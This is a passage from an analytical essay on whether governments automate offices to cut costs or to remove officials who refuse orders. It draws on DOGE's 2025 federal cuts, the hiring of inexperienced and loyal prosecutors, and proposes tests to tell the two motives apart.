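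But the cuts were also broad. GAO found declines of more than 10% at 18 of the 22 agencies it examined. Pew includes the Small Business Administration among the agencies with deep cuts, and few people would call that agency liberal. Government Executive (2026) lists mandatory attrition targets and a hiring freeze among DOGE's methods, and these can shrink an office whatever its politics.

If the administration had mainly wanted to drive out individual opponents, we might expect Democrats to have left at a higher rate than Republicans. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) found no evidence that they did, although Democrats and independents reacted much more strongly to the changes than Republicans did. But a purge of a few hundred lawyers might not show up in an average across the whole workforce.

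Bonica's analysis is decent evidence that politics influenced the cuts, but even if politics explains most of them, the analysis is weak evidence that governments will automate the offices that resist them. A president can cut an agency because he dislikes its work, whether or not its staff refuse orders. Trump presumably closed most of USAID because he wanted less foreign aid, and he would have wanted that even if its staff had obeyed every order. Ronald Reagan also targeted liberal-leaning agencies in the 1980s, according to Good Authority, long before AI could have replaced their staff.

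Nobody appears to have tested whether DOGE's 2025 cuts were larger where jobs were more exposed to AI. Pieroni et al. studied federal agencies from 2019 to 2024, just before DOGE began, using a model in which agency directors seek bigger budgets and their overseers care about elections. Agencies with more exposed occupations shifted from routine jobs towards expert ones, which looked more like reallocation than displacement.

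In *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?*, Resh, Ming and colleagues (2025) provide scores that such a test could use. They had an OpenAI model rate 435 kinds of federal job from 1 to 5 on how far AI could replace human work. Voucher examiners, secretaries and miscellaneous clerks were among the most replaceable. These scores need outside checking, because cash processing received a 1 even though it sounds as routine as voucher examining. Resh and colleagues don't compare the scores with the cuts, but they argue that the evidence doesn't support using AI to justify wholesale reductions.

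A few agencies give a rough idea of what a proper test might find:

- Federal Student Aid lost 46% of its staff. It processes huge numbers of forms, but American University also lists it among the agencies that the administration saw as hostile, so either hypothesis fits.
- The Minority Business Development Agency, which is on the same list, lost 51%. It is small, so automating its work would have saved very little.
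- Homeland Security handles an enormous amount of immigration paperwork, much of it presumably exposed to AI, and hardly shrank.

The administration also made choices that are hard to explain as careful cost-cutting. Statecraft reports that DOGE ended the most efficient programmes at USAID and forced out its chief economist, who had been brought in to push for more efficiency. Brookings has documented that agencies later had to rehire some of the workers they had fired. A government in a hurry may not make a calculation like the one above, whether it wants to save money or secure obedience.

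### Hiring people who won't refuse

The strongest objection to the motive hypothesis is that a leader who wants obedience can hire obedient people. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that removing the lawyers' refusals is worth $60 million. Automating the legal office would then have a net value of $40 million, more than automating the benefits unit. But appointing more compliant lawyers might remove 90% of the refusals, worth $54 million, and cost only $8 million in mistakes, recruitment and bad press. Its net value would be $46 million, even though it saves no wages. On these figures, automating the legal office is worth more than appointing compliant lawyers only if removing all the refusals is worth more than $120 million.

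Governments have ways to make officials more compliant that don't require AI. The Trump administration has relied heavily on appointments. *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Trump replaced lawyers who were willing to contest his interpretation of the law with lawyers who would find arguments to support it. He also created Schedule G, a new class of political posts outside the merit system. His administration made adherence to the president's policies the most important criterion in senior managers' performance reviews, and tried to have job applicants write about their favourite Trump executive order. The Policy/Career schedule made thousands of existing officials easier to dismiss. Semafor's *No more ‘Yes, Minister’* describes further pressure from X accounts and sympathetic outlets, which publicise officials' insubordination.

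Federal prosecutors are a good example. In November 2026, ProPublica's *They Just Passed the Bar. Now They're Federal Prosecutors* identified more than 50 new assistant US attorneys with less than three years of legal experience. About 20 had passed the bar exam within the previous year, and at least seven had graduated from law school that May. The true number is probably much higher, because the government redacts the names of Justice Department staff and ProPublica had to search bar records and social media to find them. More than half of the lawyers who left the department in Trump's first 18 months had at least nine years' experience.

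Inexperienced prosecutors aren't necessarily obedient, and the Justice Department may have been desperate for lawyers. It had lost more than 1,300 assistant US attorneys by the end of January 2026 and replaced only about 470, according to The New Republic's *The DOJ’s Latest Legal Hires All Have the Same Red Flag*. The Daily Beast's *Pam Bondi’s DOJ Forced to Lower Hiring Standards After Lawyers Quit* reports that in March the department suspended its requirement of at least one year's experience, citing an "exigent hiring need".

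But loyalty also seems to have mattered. Chad Mizelle, until recently the department's chief of staff, publicly invited lawyers who "support President Trump" to contact him about becoming prosecutors. Stephen Miller, a senior White House official, shared a similar appeal and added, "Patriots needed." Federal law forbids the government to discriminate by political affiliation when hiring, but the administration may not need to. The Independent's *Justice Department loses thousands of staff* reports that many of the people still applying tend to share Trump's politics. A former dean of Georgetown's law school said that virtually none of its graduates now apply.

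New prosecutors may also find it harder to refuse an order than their predecessors did. Someone in her first month may not realise that the order is unusual, and she doesn't have the reputation that gets an experienced prosecutor another job after resigning.

Managers can also limit employees' power to refuse work without replacing anyone. A former white-collar crime prosecutor in South Florida told ProPublica that he and his colleagues couldn't decline an immigration case without the US attorney's permission. Nationally, the number of people facing immigration-related charges rose by almost 50%, while drug prosecutions fell by about 10%. The administration changed what prosecutors worked on while humans still made the charging decisions.

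Replacing these people with software would also leave leaders with nobody to blame. For example, a president can dismiss a prosecutor whose case collapses.

Governments have difficulty hiring compliant people when they need thousands of them. ProPublica has tracked nearly 100,000 petitions from immigrants who say the government is detaining them unlawfully, and an assistant US attorney has to defend the government in each case. An acting US attorney in Washington State said his office couldn't handle all the petitions. A government that can't find enough willing lawyers has an obvious reason to let AI draft the replies. But the petitions are also numerous and fairly similar, so a manager who cared only about cost might also use AI for them.

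### What would distinguish the hypotheses?

Comparing offices that cost about the same to automate but differ in their power to refuse would be more informative than counting which agencies use the most AI. Some offices handle a lot of routine work and also do things their leaders dislike, so either motive could explain why they were automated. Suppose a department has two legal offices with the same number of lawyers on the same pay. One drafts leases, and the other can block the secretary's plans. On cost alone, the department should automate the lease office first, since mistakes in leases are usually cheaper to fix. If it instead starts by letting software make the decisions in the office that can block the secretary, cost is a poor explanation.

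The timing of automation could also help reveal a department's motive. A department that wants to save money is likely to automate when models become cheaper or its budget shrinks. One that wants obedience is more likely to automate soon after its lawyers have blocked something it wanted to do, and it may accept software that costs more than the lawyers did.

A change of president would provide another test. A Democratic president would probably find different officials obstructive, perhaps those at the immigration agencies. The offices under most pressure to automate should then change if governments target the ones that resist them, but stay much the same if governments target the ones that are cheapest to replace, because a benefits form is equally routine under either party.

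Researchers could test this by repeating Bonica's regression with AI adoption instead of layoffs as the outcome, and adding measures of exposure and of each office's power to refuse. The federal AI inventories would be an incomplete starting point. With only around a hundred agencies, the regression might miss a modest effect, so data on individual offices would be better.

Finding little automation in legal offices wouldn't refute the motive hypothesis, because their leaders may already have found lawyers who agree with them. The best test is an office where leaders have repeatedly failed to find willing people. If software there still does only the drafting, even though it could do more, the motive hypothesis is probably wrong.
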